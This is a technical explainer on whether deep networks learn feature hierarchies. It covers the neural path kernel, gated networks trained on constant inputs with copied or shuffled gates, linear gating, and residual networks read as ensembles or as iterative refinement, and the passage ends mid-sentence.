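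In the example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (1, 2) is 4. The first layer's gates are (1, 1) and (0, 1), so only unit b is active for both inputs. The second layer's gates are (0, 1) for both inputs, so only unit d is active for both. The kernel is therefore 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. This matches the table, where the two paths active for both inputs start at x1 and x2 and contribute 2 × 1 and 1 × 2, for a total of 4.

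By the same rule, the kernel of (2, 1) with itself is 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, and that of (1, 2) with itself is 5. After rescaling so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the similarity between the two is 4/√50, or about 0.57, compared with 0.8 for the raw inputs. The kernel similarity is lower because a is on for only one of the two inputs.

The fraction of active paths that two inputs share is the product of the fractions of active units they share in each layer, so it shrinks with depth. Two inputs that share 80% of their active units in every layer share 41% of their active paths after four layers and 11% after ten. The product doesn't depend on the order of the layers, which is why Lakshminarayanan and Singh went on to shuffle the gates of different layers.

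### Fixed gates in an infinitely wide network

So far the kernel only describes a network. To show that it also governs what a network learns, Lakshminarayanan and Singh connected it to an existing theory of very wide networks. That theory uses the neural tangent kernel,

NTK(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes with each weight. The kernel is large if a training step that corrects the output for x′ also shifts the output for x. When a network learns by gradient descent with very small steps and squared error, the errors e on the training examples follow

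de/dt = −NTK · e

with the kernel written as a matrix over all pairs of training examples. In an ordinary network this matrix changes as the weights do. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a fully trained ReLU network is equivalent to a method with one fixed kernel if it is wide enough and its weights start at random. They could then calculate how accurate an infinitely wide network would be without training one.

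The theorem of Lakshminarayanan and Singh concerns a fully connected network whose gates never change during training. As the width w grows, the neural tangent kernel at the start of training converges to a multiple of the neural path kernel:

NTK(x, x′) → L · σ^(2(L−1)) · K(x, x′)

The starting weights must also be statistically independent of the gates, and each must be +σ or −σ with equal probability, where σ is proportional to 1/√w.

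The constant comes from the derivatives of the path values. A path's value is a product of L weights, so its derivative with respect to one of them is the product of the other L − 1. The square of that derivative is σ^(2(L−1)), and summing over the path's L weights gives Lσ^(2(L−1)). Pairs of different paths contribute nothing on average. Even if they share the weight in question, they use different weights in some other layer, and those are equally likely to be positive or negative. The random variation around this average disappears as the network widens. If we keep the gates of the small example and redraw its weights in this way, the average tangent kernel for the two inputs is 3σ⁴ × 4 = 12σ⁴.

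Under these conditions, inputs affect what the weights learn only through their pairwise dot products and the overlap of their gates. The original theorem does not cover convolutional networks, which the experiments below use, but Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended it in 2021 to convolutional networks that average over the whole image. In that case, the kernel sums the similarities between one input and every shifted version of the other.

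An ordinary ReLU network violates the independence condition because the same weights set the gates and compute the output. For example, if a unit with positive inputs is on, its incoming weights cannot all be negative. Using the same weights for both can also limit which gates are possible. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) considers inputs that each combine an object with a context, and proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can switch its gates by context but not by particular combinations of object and context.

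Lakshminarayanan and Singh defend the assumption of fixed gates by pointing out that activations change less during training as a network gets wider. This is reasonable for infinitely wide networks, but it gives no reason to think that the gates of a practical network stay fixed, and their experiments suggest that the gates change.

### Two networks, one for the gates

Lakshminarayanan and Singh separated gates from weights in practice by using a unit from *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019). The unit has two weight vectors, u and v, and for an incoming vector h it outputs v·h if u·h is positive and 0 otherwise. If u and v are equal, it is a ReLU unit.

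A deep gated network extends this to a whole network. It consists of two copies of one architecture with separate weights. The gating network is an ordinary ReLU network that produces a gate of 0 or 1 at every unit for each image. The weight network has no ReLUs. Each of its units multiplies its weighted sum by the gate of the corresponding unit in the gating network. The 2020 paper calls these two networks the feature network and the value network. In these first experiments, both networks receive the image.

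The main test proceeds as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ReLU network on the task.
2. Copy its weights into the gating network and freeze them, so that each image always produces the same gates.
3. Give the weight network new random weights.
4. Train only the weight network.

For comparison, one version keeps the gating network's initial random weights, so its gates still vary from image to image but reflect no training. Another version trains both networks together. Gradient descent can't train the gating network through hard gates, because a hard gate's output stays the same when its input changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Lakshminarayanan and Singh therefore used a soft gate in this version, 1/(1 + exp(−4z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

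The experiments used two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks had four convolutional layers, with or without a step that averages each channel over the whole image. SGD and Adam are two variants of gradient descent. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ordinary network that the copied gates closed.

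| Network and training method | Random gates | Gates trained alongside | Copied gates | Ordinary network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, no averaging, Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
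| CIFAR-10, averaging, SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, averaging, Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh emphasize the last row, which compares networks of the same size, trained in the same way, whose gates come from different sources. Random gates gave 67.09% and copied gates 79.68%, so learning in the gates added almost 13 points. The ordinary network did only slightly better, at 80.32%. Starting the weight network with the same random weights as the gating network, as in an ordinary ReLU network, gave 67.08%, so the independence assumption did no visible harm here.

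Lakshminarayanan and Singh also used these figures to explain a gap that Arora and colleagues had left open: the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network reached 77.43% on CIFAR-10, 5 to 6 points less than its finite counterpart. They concluded that the difference comes from learning in the gates, which hardly change during training in the infinite limit. Only the networks with learnt gates beat the kernel. The network with random gates did worse than the kernel even though it is also finite, so being finite cannot be the whole reason for the gap.

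### Evidence that the gates learn

Two further experiments support the claim that training improves the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh saved a network after every ten epochs (passes through the training data) and copied the gates from each of the six saved versions. Accuracy with the copied gates rose with each version, from 72% to 79.43%, so the gates had improved gradually rather than settling early in training.

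The other experiment measured the kernel directly, without training a new set of weights. A fully connected network learned to tell the digit 4 from the digit 7. For 200 images with labels y of +1 or −1, Lakshminarayanan and Singh calculated

ν = yᵀ K⁻¹ y

after scaling K to a constant total. This number is low if the kernel's main directions of variation line up with the labels, so that a method using it can fit them easily. It fell during training. The dot products between the images cannot change, so the overlaps between their active paths must have changed in a way that suits the labels.

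### How much of the learning is in the gates?

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the useful information that a ReLU network learns. The table supports this for the network with averaging, but much less for the others. With plain SGD and no averaging, copying the gates closed only about half of the gap, and training new weights did not close the remaining four points.

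A network with random gates got 67% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so most of the accuracy above chance did not depend on trained gates. In *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh tried the reverse, training only the gates and keeping the weights frozen at random values. This network got 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 71% for the ordinary network and 39% for a network with no gates. A very similar network with random gates and trained weights got 65%, so training only the weights seems to work better than training only the gates.

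The copying experiment also lets the new weights learn from all 50,000 labelled images again. It shows that the old weights can be replaced, given the gates and the training data. The old weights may still have contained a lot of information, which the new weights could relearn from the images.

Differences in architecture weaken the comparison with the infinite-width kernel. The kernel's 77.43% is for an 11-layer network, whose finite version reached 83.30%. The network in the copying experiment has only four convolutional layers. A fair test would run the 11-layer network with copied gates and with random gates, then compare both results with that network's kernel.

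Kernels have also improved a great deal since then. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10 after expanding the training set 20-fold with altered copies of the images. This is well above every result in the table and involves no learning in the gates, so high accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't require such learning. Yang and colleagues (2023) modified the infinite limit so that intermediate layers can again learn from the data. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2023), in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines*, extended the resulting method to convolutional networks and reached 92.7%. Their method differs from that of Adlam and colleagues in too many other ways for the 1.5-point gap to measure how much learning in the intermediate layers adds to accuracy.

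The dataset also matters. On MNIST, random gates were only about two points worse than the ordinary network. According to Lakshminarayanan and Singh, Fiat and colleagues had also found that ReLU networks with one hidden layer only slightly outperformed networks with random gates on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. Learning the gates may matter more on harder tasks, but this is a guess based on one easy and one moderately hard dataset. In 2021 Lakshminarayanan and Singh built gated versions of much larger networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, and found them only about 3% worse than the originals on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, they trained those gates together with the weights, so the result does not show how well new weights would do with copied gates at that size.

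Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue that layered features cannot explain why some of their finite networks do better than others, because hidden layers learn features in all of them, including those with random gates. But the features could still be better in some networks than in others. The copied gates also come from an ordinary network, in which each layer works on the output of the one below. The weight network could have built its own hierarchy too, since it received the image as input, but Lakshminarayanan and Singh later ruled this out by giving it a constant instead.

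### Keeping the gates and randomising everything else

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, tested trained networks without training any new weights, which could have compensated for the damage. They split each unit's output into its sign and its magnitude. For a ReLU unit, the sign is the gate, which is on when the output is positive and off otherwise. The split also works for smoother activation functions such as GELU, SiLU and tanh.

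An image was first run through the network to record every sign. In a second run, random numbers replaced the magnitudes in every layer, and the recorded signs were restored at each layer. ResNet-18, a classifier with residual connections, kept an accuracy of 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10 with all four activation functions. Results were worse for plain networks, which have no residual connections and were tested on photographs of house numbers. The ReLU version lost about 36 percentage points, and only the tanh version stayed close to its original accuracy, with a loss of about 2 points. The existing weights of a plain ReLU network therefore rely on magnitudes, although retrained weights might not need to.

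Flipping 20% of the signs while keeping the magnitudes reduced every network's accuracy to roughly chance. This test is harsher than it sounds because a flipped sign affects all the layers above, whereas the other test repaired the signs at every layer. Göring and colleagues intended this asymmetry and discuss it. In a ReLU network, flipping also turns an output of 3 into −3, which no ReLU unit can produce and the next layer has never received. But tanh networks also fell to roughly chance, and this objection does not apply to them because tanh outputs can be positive or negative.

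Göring and colleagues also examined the overlap of gates between images. They classified each test image by finding the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer and taking a majority vote. In sufficiently wide and deep networks, this was about as accurate as the network itself. They also trained networks with a penalty for similar gates among images of the same class. A network with SiLU units still got 97% of its training images right, but its accuracy on new images fell to about 40%. The network evidently needed images of the same class to share active units to recognise new images, but not to memorise the training set. They acknowledge that the penalty may also have disturbed other properties of the network.

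All of these networks are small image classifiers, and Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work. The approach is harder to apply to transformers because attention also controls which information gets through. Attention weights vary continuously between 0 and 1, so a record of which units are on or off leaves out part of the routing.

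## Training on a constant input with shuffled gates

In the copying experiment, the weight network received the image as well as the gates, so it could still have built a feature hierarchy from the pixels. In 2021 Lakshminarayanan and Singh gave the weight network a vector of ones in place of every image. They also applied the gates of one layer to the units of another, to break up any layer-by-layer structure. About six months later, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues repeated both tests on more networks and with gates copied from trained classifiers. The two changes together never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point in those networks.

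### Ones in place of the image

The gating network still receives the photograph, so everything that distinguishes one photograph from another has to reach the weight network through the gates.

For the main results, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues copied and froze the gates as in the earlier experiment. The two small architectures were a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 128 units and a convolutional network with four layers of 128 filters. The two large ones were VGG-16 and ResNet-110.

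A network with four hidden layers has four sets of gates, which normally go to layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the weight network. There are 24 possible orders, so each small architecture has 23 shuffled versions. Each network kept the same order throughout training and testing, so its weights could adapt to it. The table shows test accuracy in per cent. For the small networks, the shuffled columns give averages over the 23 orders.

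| Network and dataset | Ordinary network | Copied gates, image | Copied gates, ones | Shuffled gates, image | Shuffled gates, ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

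Accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points across the 23 orders, about as much as across repeated runs of a single order, so no order worked much worse than the average. Memorisation can't explain the results, even though large networks can memorise random labels, because it would not help VGG-16 classify 93% of new photographs correctly.

The shuffling was much milder in the large networks. VGG-16 has five blocks of two or three convolutional layers, and the number of filters differs between most blocks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the gates only within each block. In a block of three, the middle layer keeps its gates, and no gates move by more than two layers. If the gates of VGG-16 run from simple to abstract, the reversal preserves that order from block to block. ResNet-110 is a harder test because each block has 36 layers, so the reversal moves the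 first layer's gates to the 36th. Shuffling lowered accuracy there by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

The results also held when the gating network started from random weights and learned alongside the weight network. When the weight network received the image, all ones, or all ones with shuffled gates, the small convolutional network reached 77.2%, 77.7% and 77.8%, and VGG-16 reached 93.0%, 93.0% and 92.9%. This version used soft gates during training, which also carry some information about how strongly a unit responds. The copied gates are a cleaner test because they are either 0 or 1.

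### What the kernel predicts

In a fully connected network, the neural path kernel multiplies the dot product of two inputs by the number of active units they share in each hidden layer. If both inputs are vectors of ones, the dot product is the number of input coordinates, which is 784 for every pair of MNIST images. The other factors are unchanged, so the kernel still depends on the images through their gates. Shuffling the gates changes the order of these factors but not their product.

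The theory makes a stronger prediction about shuffling than about the constant input. In an infinitely wide, fully connected network with fixed gates, shuffling leaves the kernel unchanged, so training should lead to the same predictions. A constant input changes the kernel, which no longer depends on the similarity between the pixels. The theory shows that information about the image remains, but only the experiment could establish whether the remaining kernel classifies as well as the original one.

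Even the prediction about shuffling is less exact for convolutional networks. A path through such a network also moves from place to place in the image, so we can't count the shared paths by multiplying one total per layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue that the kernel is still insensitive to shifts of the image and that the gates remain correlated. This makes the result plausible, but their theorem doesn't guarantee the accuracies on photographs.

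The product also suggests that the weight network needs depth, even though the order of its layers matters so little, because depth makes images easier to tell apart. Two images that share 80% of their active units in every layer are only 41% similar in a stack of four layers. If we placed all the gates side by side in a single layer, the similarity would be a sum over the original layers, and the same two images would be 80% similar however many layers supplied the gates.

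Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) compared the two arrangements. They combined 16 separate ReLU networks, each with one convolutional layer, and also built a VGG-16 weight network whose 16 layers of gates each came from a single linear layer. The stacked VGG-16 version was about 10 points more accurate, but the 16 separate networks did not learn together, so the arrangement of the gates may not account for the whole difference.

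### The small network with ones as input

The network from the previous section has units a and b in its first layer and c and d in its second. It outputs 2 for the input (2, 1) and 3 for (1, 2). Suppose we keep its gates and weights but feed the weight network (1, 1) in both cases.

The weights into a are (1, −1), so its sum is now 0. The weights into b are (1, 1), so its sum is 2. Unit d subtracts a from b, and c is off for both examples, so the output is 2 for both. Although a is on for the first example and off for the second, this doesn't affect the output with the old weights, because a contributes 0 even when it is on.

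New weights can. If we change the weights into a to (1, 0) and those into b to (1, 2), their sums become 1 and 3:

- For (2, 1), both units are on and the output is −1 + 3 = 2.
- For (1, 2), only b is on and the output is 3.

The network gives its original outputs again without receiving either input.

We can also swap the gates of the two layers. In the first layer, a is then off and b is on for both examples. In the second layer, c is on only for (2, 1). Let the weights into b be (1, 0), the weight from b to c be −1 and the weight from b to d be 3. Unit b outputs 1 for both examples, so the network outputs −1 + 3 = 2 for (2, 1) and 3 for (1, 2). Only the second layer now distinguishes the two examples.

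With ones as input, the kernel between the two examples is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, whichever layer comes first. Their kernels with themselves are 4 and 2, so after rescaling their similarity is 2/√8, or about 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the real inputs. The examples are harder to tell apart, but they are still different.

A weight network that receives ones cannot recover some information about the original input. The inputs (4, 2) and (2, 1) produce the same gates, so the network must give both the same output, whatever its weights, whereas the original network gave 4 and 2 respectively. This matters little for recognising digits, because doubling an image's brightness doesn't change the digit, but it would matter if the task were to estimate brightness.

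### The hierarchy may have moved to the gating network

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the weight network learns path by path rather than layer by layer. In the 2022 paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues go further and advise against looking for interpretable features in the weight network. They illustrate this with the outputs of two filters per layer in three weight networks with the same gates. One network received the image, one received an input of all ones, and one received all ones with the gates shuffled. Since all three classify about equally well, they argue that features a person could recognise are not an inherent part of what a weight network learns.

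This is convincing evidence that the weight network needs neither the pixels nor the original order of the gates. The usual account, in which features are built up from the pixels, would predict a large drop in accuracy. But the copied gates come from an ordinary ReLU network that did receive the image and computed its gates layer by layer. The constant input removes the image from the bottom of the weight network, but the gates supply information about it at every layer. By the fourth layer, the ReLU network has already processed this information through three layers.

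The last set of gates may be nearly enough to classify the image, as it was in the wide, deep networks of Göring and colleagues. If so, shuffling would only change the layer at which the weight network receives this information. Göring and colleagues also trained 360 fully connected networks with 1 to 12 hidden layers. In those with a single hidden layer, the signs could not replace the full network, even when the layer had 4,096 units. Good gates apparently need several layers beneath them, as we would expect if the gating network contained the hierarchy.

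The advice about interpretation is also hard to apply to an ordinary network, which has only one set of weights. Those weights set the gates, so we can't ignore them as we might ignore the weight network. Zeiler and Fergus found edges in early layers and dogs in late ones by studying an ordinary classifier. The gating network is the counterpart of that classifier here, and the constant input doesn't affect it.

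### Gates without ReLUs

Lakshminarayanan and Singh had already built a network that helps to test this objection. In a deep linearly gated network, the gating network has no ReLUs. A stack of linear layers amounts to a single linear operation, so the sum that decides a gate in layer ℓ is

z_ℓ = W_ℓ · W_(ℓ−1) · … · W_1 · x

where the W's are the weight matrices up to that layer. Each gate is on if some weighted sum of the pixels is positive. This is as true of the last layer as of the first, so late gates can't be more complex functions of the image than early ones. The weight network again receives ones.

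Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained the gating and weight networks together, using the settings for the corresponding ordinary network. They replaced max pooling in the gating network with average pooling, which is linear, and also tested a version that kept max pooling. In another version, each layer's gates came from a separate single linear layer. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

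| Network | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 93.6 | 73.4 | 94.0 | 72.7 |
| Linear gates with max pooling | 92.1 | 69.1 | 89.5 | 66.9 |
| Linear gates | 87.0 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| Single-layer linear gates | 84.9 | 56.3 | 80.1 | 49.8 |
| Deep linear network, no gates | 37.8 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 16.9 |

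A linear VGG-16 gets only 37.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself, but when linear functions of the same kind control the gates of a second network, that network reaches 87.0%. Most of the accuracy above chance therefore doesn't require gates that build on one another nonlinearly. This seriously challenges the view that deep networks need a feature hierarchy to work at all.

The remaining gap is large. On CIFAR-10, linear gates double the error of VGG-16, from 6.4% to 13.0%, and on CIFAR-100 they lower accuracy by 12 points. Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe this as recovering more than 83.5% of the ordinary accuracy, which makes the drop sound smaller than it is. A gating network with ReLUs, trained alongside a weight network that received all ones as input, reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10, so the six-point drop from there comes from the change to the gating network and not from the constant input.

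Max pooling closes most of the gap for VGG-16. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider it a fairly harmless nonlinearity because it only selects some of the values it receives. That may be true of the first pooling step, but later steps select among values that already depend on earlier selections. A VGG-16 with max pooling, no ReLUs and no separate gates reached 88.3%, slightly more than the version with purely linear gates. Max pooling evidently allows much layered, nonlinear processing, so the 92.1% can't be counted as a result achieved without a hierarchy.

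Two other findings don't fully fit either view. A deep linear gating network did 2 to 13 points better than single linear layers, although in principle the two can represent the same functions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to the way deep linear networks learn, but did not investigate further. In the 2021 experiments with single-layer gates, accuracy was about two points lower when the weight network received the real image instead of ones.

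Network size also makes a difference. In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained networks with five convolutional layers of 26 filters each. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version reached 72.17% accuracy and the version with linear gates and a constant input reached 72.2%. With ResNet-110, the ordinary network was ahead again, by 94% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and 73% to 67% on CIFAR-100. Both versions of ResNet-110 classified all their training images correctly, so the version with linear gates was flexible enough to fit the data but generalised less well to new images.

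### Paths as regions of the input

A linear gate divides the input space along a flat boundary, a hyperplane, and is on for inputs on one side. A path is active where all of its gates are on, which is the region where their half-spaces overlap. If the weight network receives ones as its input, each path adds a constant to the output inside its region and nothing outside it.

The regions where a path is active can be more complicated in an ordinary ReLU network than in one with linear gates. Lorik and colleagues give an example with a single number as input, where a path is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5, but not in between. Linear gates can't produce a region with a gap like this.

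To see what the gates learn, Lorik and colleagues trained networks with five layers of 16 units on points around a circle. The target value changed slowly along the top half and rapidly along the bottom half. Both the ordinary network and the one with linear gates soon had many more active paths for points in the top half. The paper shows four fifth-layer units for the linear gates, and three of them were on for roughly the whole top half. With fixed random gates, training took more than 2,000 passes through the data instead of about 200.

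They found the same preference for easy regions on images of clothing, after artificially complicating the labels of half the classes. They regard this as a weakness of gradient descent, which assigns the most paths to the part of the problem that needs them least. In this account, the units in every layer are half-spaces, although training makes those in later layers cluster together.

Lorik and colleagues suspect that ReLU networks learn in a similar way. They also object to the hierarchical view on the grounds that nobody had shown a network learning a hierarchy that exists in its data. Petrini's artificial data, whose features are made of interchangeable lower-level ones, are an answer to that objection. The similar behaviour on the circle is suggestive, but points on a circle don't have parts that combine into objects, so there is little reason for a network to form a hierarchy there.

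### Recovering a decision tree from the gates

In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) tested whether linear gates find features that are known to exist in the data. They labelled points on a 100-dimensional sphere with a decision tree, which assigns a label after four tests of which side of a hyperplane the point lies on. The tree has 15 hyperplanes, and the label can change only at these hyperplanes.

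The experiment used a network with four layers of 20 linear gates, trained on 30,000 points. Its weight network started from the same vector for every point instead of from the image. The distance between two hyperplanes was the distance between their unit normal vectors, ignoring sign, which is typically about 1.4 for random hyperplanes in this many dimensions. Before training, no gate was closer than 1.17 to any hyperplane in the tree. Afterwards, every hyperplane in the tree had a gate within 0.1 of it, and 13 of the 80 gates were within 0.3 of the tree's first hyperplane.

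Finding that first hyperplane is surprising because it gives no information about the label by itself. Banerjee and colleagues designed the tree so that positive and negative points are equally common on both sides of it. The hyperplane becomes informative only within a smaller region, defined by the answers to the tree's other questions. The researchers propose that layers help one another in the same way, with some gates restricting the network to a region in which another gate's hyperplane separates the labels.

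This gives layers a purpose that is compatible with shuffling. Each label in the tree depends on four answers, and the region where all four hold is the same in whatever order we ask the questions. The layers therefore depend on one another but can come in any order. A network can compute a decision tree with gates that do not build on one another, even though the tree looks like a hierarchy.

Banerjee and colleagues then rebuilt the tree from the gates. They took the largest cluster of gates as the first hyperplane, split the data along it, trained a new network on each half and repeated the procedure. This tree classified 88.2% of new points correctly, compared with 94.3% for the network with linear gates and 82.3% for an ordinary ReLU network. CART, a standard method that chooses one split at a time, got 54.5%, hardly better than guessing.

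In 500 dimensions, however, the network with linear gates reached only 65.1%. Widening the layers from 20 to 100 units in the 100-dimensional case brought more gates to the first hyperplane but left several other hyperplanes without a close match. The labels also come from flat boundaries, the kind linear gates can represent, so the advantage over the ReLU network is weak evidence of how the two would compare on other data.

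Twenty real tabular datasets, such as bank records and census data, give a fairer comparison. The network with linear gates scored higher than the ReLU network on 18 of them, though by less than a point on half of those. Gates that build on one another seem to add little on tables but a lot on large image tasks. A hierarchy in the gating network is a natural explanation, since pixels combine into edges and parts, but the training settings for VGG-16 and ResNet-110 could also explain the difference because they were developed for ordinary networks. Banerjee and colleagues say they have no insight into why the bent boundaries of ReLU gates might be better than flat ones.

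### Patterns in the gates of ordinary classifiers

Does any of this carry over to standard networks, whose gates are not linear? Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, examined the gates of trained ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. If we hold all the gates at their values for an image x, then apart from biases, a ReLU network's score for a class is a dot product:

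score(x) = ⟨ν(x), x⟩

The vector ν(x) has one number per pixel, so we can display it as an image. Each number is the sum of the values of all active paths from that pixel. In a ReLU network, ν(x) equals the gradient of the score, which usually looks like noise.

Satkiewicz and colleagues suspected that hard gates are part of the reason, because a unit just below zero contributes nothing even if it belongs to a pattern that is otherwise present. They replaced each gate with a number between 0 and 1 when calculating ν, but left the network's computation unchanged. On 1,000 photographs, this lowered an error score for ResNet50's explanations from 83.3 to 6.0. The score measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of altering the image.

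They also added the softened pattern for a chosen class to a photograph, recalculated the pattern, and repeated this ten times. With "ostrich" as the class, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. The same procedure with ordinary gradients produced mostly noise.

The gates of an ordinary classifier together select patterns that people can recognise. But the softened version no longer reproduces the score exactly, so the clearest pictures only approximate what the network computes. Each picture also combines the gates of every layer, so we can't tell from it whether a beak comes from late gates that depend on early ones, as in a hierarchy, or from many gates that each respond to the pixels independently.

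## Deleting, reordering and resetting whole layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from two kinds of trained image classifier. This ruined the output of one kind but not the other, whereas the strong form of the hierarchy claim predicts that it should ruin both.

One network was a ResNet with 110 layers, most of them grouped into 54 residual blocks. The researchers trained it on CIFAR-10, deleted the computation of a single block but kept its skip connection, and tested the network without further training. The error hardly changed for most blocks, but rose modestly for the few that shrink the image and change the number of channels. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved much the same way.

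The other was a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections. Veit and colleagues gave every layer 128 channels so that the remaining layers would still fit together after a deletion. Removing any layer raised the error to about 90%, no better than guessing.

VGG's collapse when a layer is deleted is weaker evidence for a hierarchy than it looks. In a plain network, nothing makes channel 5 of one layer correspond to channel 5 of the next. The layer above the deleted one therefore receives 128 channels that don't match those it was trained on, however much useful information they contain. Zeiler and Fergus found that a plain network trained without some of its layers can do nearly as well as the full network.

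### Routes through residual blocks

For two residual blocks with computations f_1 and f_2, the hidden states are

h_1 = h_0 + f_1(h_0)

h_2 = h_1 + f_2(h_1) = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))

If we delete the first block of a residual network, h_2 becomes h_0 + f_2(h_0). The second block still receives h_0, which is most of its usual input if f_1(h_0) is small. In a plain network the output is f_2(f_1(h_0)), and deleting the first layer changes the second layer's input from f_1(h_0) to h_0, which may be completely different from f_1(h_0).

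Suppose that each block multiplies its input by 0.1 and that the input is 1. The residual network then outputs

1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.21

The four terms correspond to the routes around both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Deleting the first block removes two of these routes but lowers the output only to 1.1. A plain network with the same layers outputs 0.01, and deleting one layer makes the output ten times as large.

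With ReLUs the routes don't separate into a simple sum, because f_2 of a sum is not the sum of two f_2 terms. But n blocks still give 2^n routes, and each deletion halves the number. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proved a related result, that the neural path kernel of a ResNet is a sum of kernels, one for each subnetwork formed by skipping some of the blocks.

Most routes through 54 blocks pass through about half of them, and more than 95% pass through 19 to 35. To find out which routes matter in training, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole network and sent the gradient back along one route at a time. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route. Long routes are common but carry almost no gradient, so nearly all of the total gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all routes.

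They then trained a network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that the routes averaged 11.5 blocks in length. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training, so very long routes are evidently not needed for learning. But the gradient only shows what drives learning, not which routes a trained network relies on to classify an image.

The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more blocks. With ten blocks gone, it was around 20%. They describe this as a slight drop in performance, though the error had more than tripled. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely. If a network has n blocks and we delete d of them, the fraction of routes through x blocks that survives is

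C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. After ten deletions, about one route in a thousand remains overall. By this formula, 34% of the routes through 5 blocks survive, 10% of those through 10, and 1.5% of those through 17. Short routes survive best, as Veit and colleagues emphasise, but even in the range that matters most for training the majority are gone.

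Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, in proportion to how far the new order departed from the old. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) points out that two blocks can be swapped only within the same stage of a ResNet, where all hidden states have the same shape. If features become more abstract from stage to stage, the swaps preserve that progression, much as reversing the gates within each block of VGG-16 did.

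### An ensemble or a repeated correction?

Veit and colleagues compare a ResNet to an ensemble, a group of classifiers whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble gets only slightly worse with each member it loses. The comparison is loose because the routes through a ResNet share weights and train together, and they say that ResNets are not strict ensembles.

Greff and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how a block can work properly when its input changes. They propose that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and that later blocks refine the estimate without moving to a new level of abstraction. If a_k is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it is converging to, the estimate should be right on average:

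E[a_k − A] = 0

In a 50-layer ResNet tested on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average error was close to zero in the first three of four stages, and its spread narrowed from block to block. The narrowing is weak evidence if A was the output of the stage's last block, as seems likely, because a running sum of random steps also gets closer to its own endpoint. Visualisations that Greff and colleagues reproduce from another study are more persuasive. After the first block of a stage, the nine image patches that most strongly activated one filter were six shiny highlights and three lamps. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights. The filter still detected highlights but had become more selective.

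Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a mathematical reason to expect refinement. Let L be the network's error, viewed as a function of the hidden state h. If a block makes only a small change F(h), then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h

Training lowers the left side, so it favours blocks whose output points against the gradient ∂L/∂h. Such a block acts like a step of gradient descent on the hidden state rather than the weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the angle between each block's output and the gradient in four ResNets. On average, every block's output pointed against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks.

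The two readings agree about most deletions but differ in other cases:
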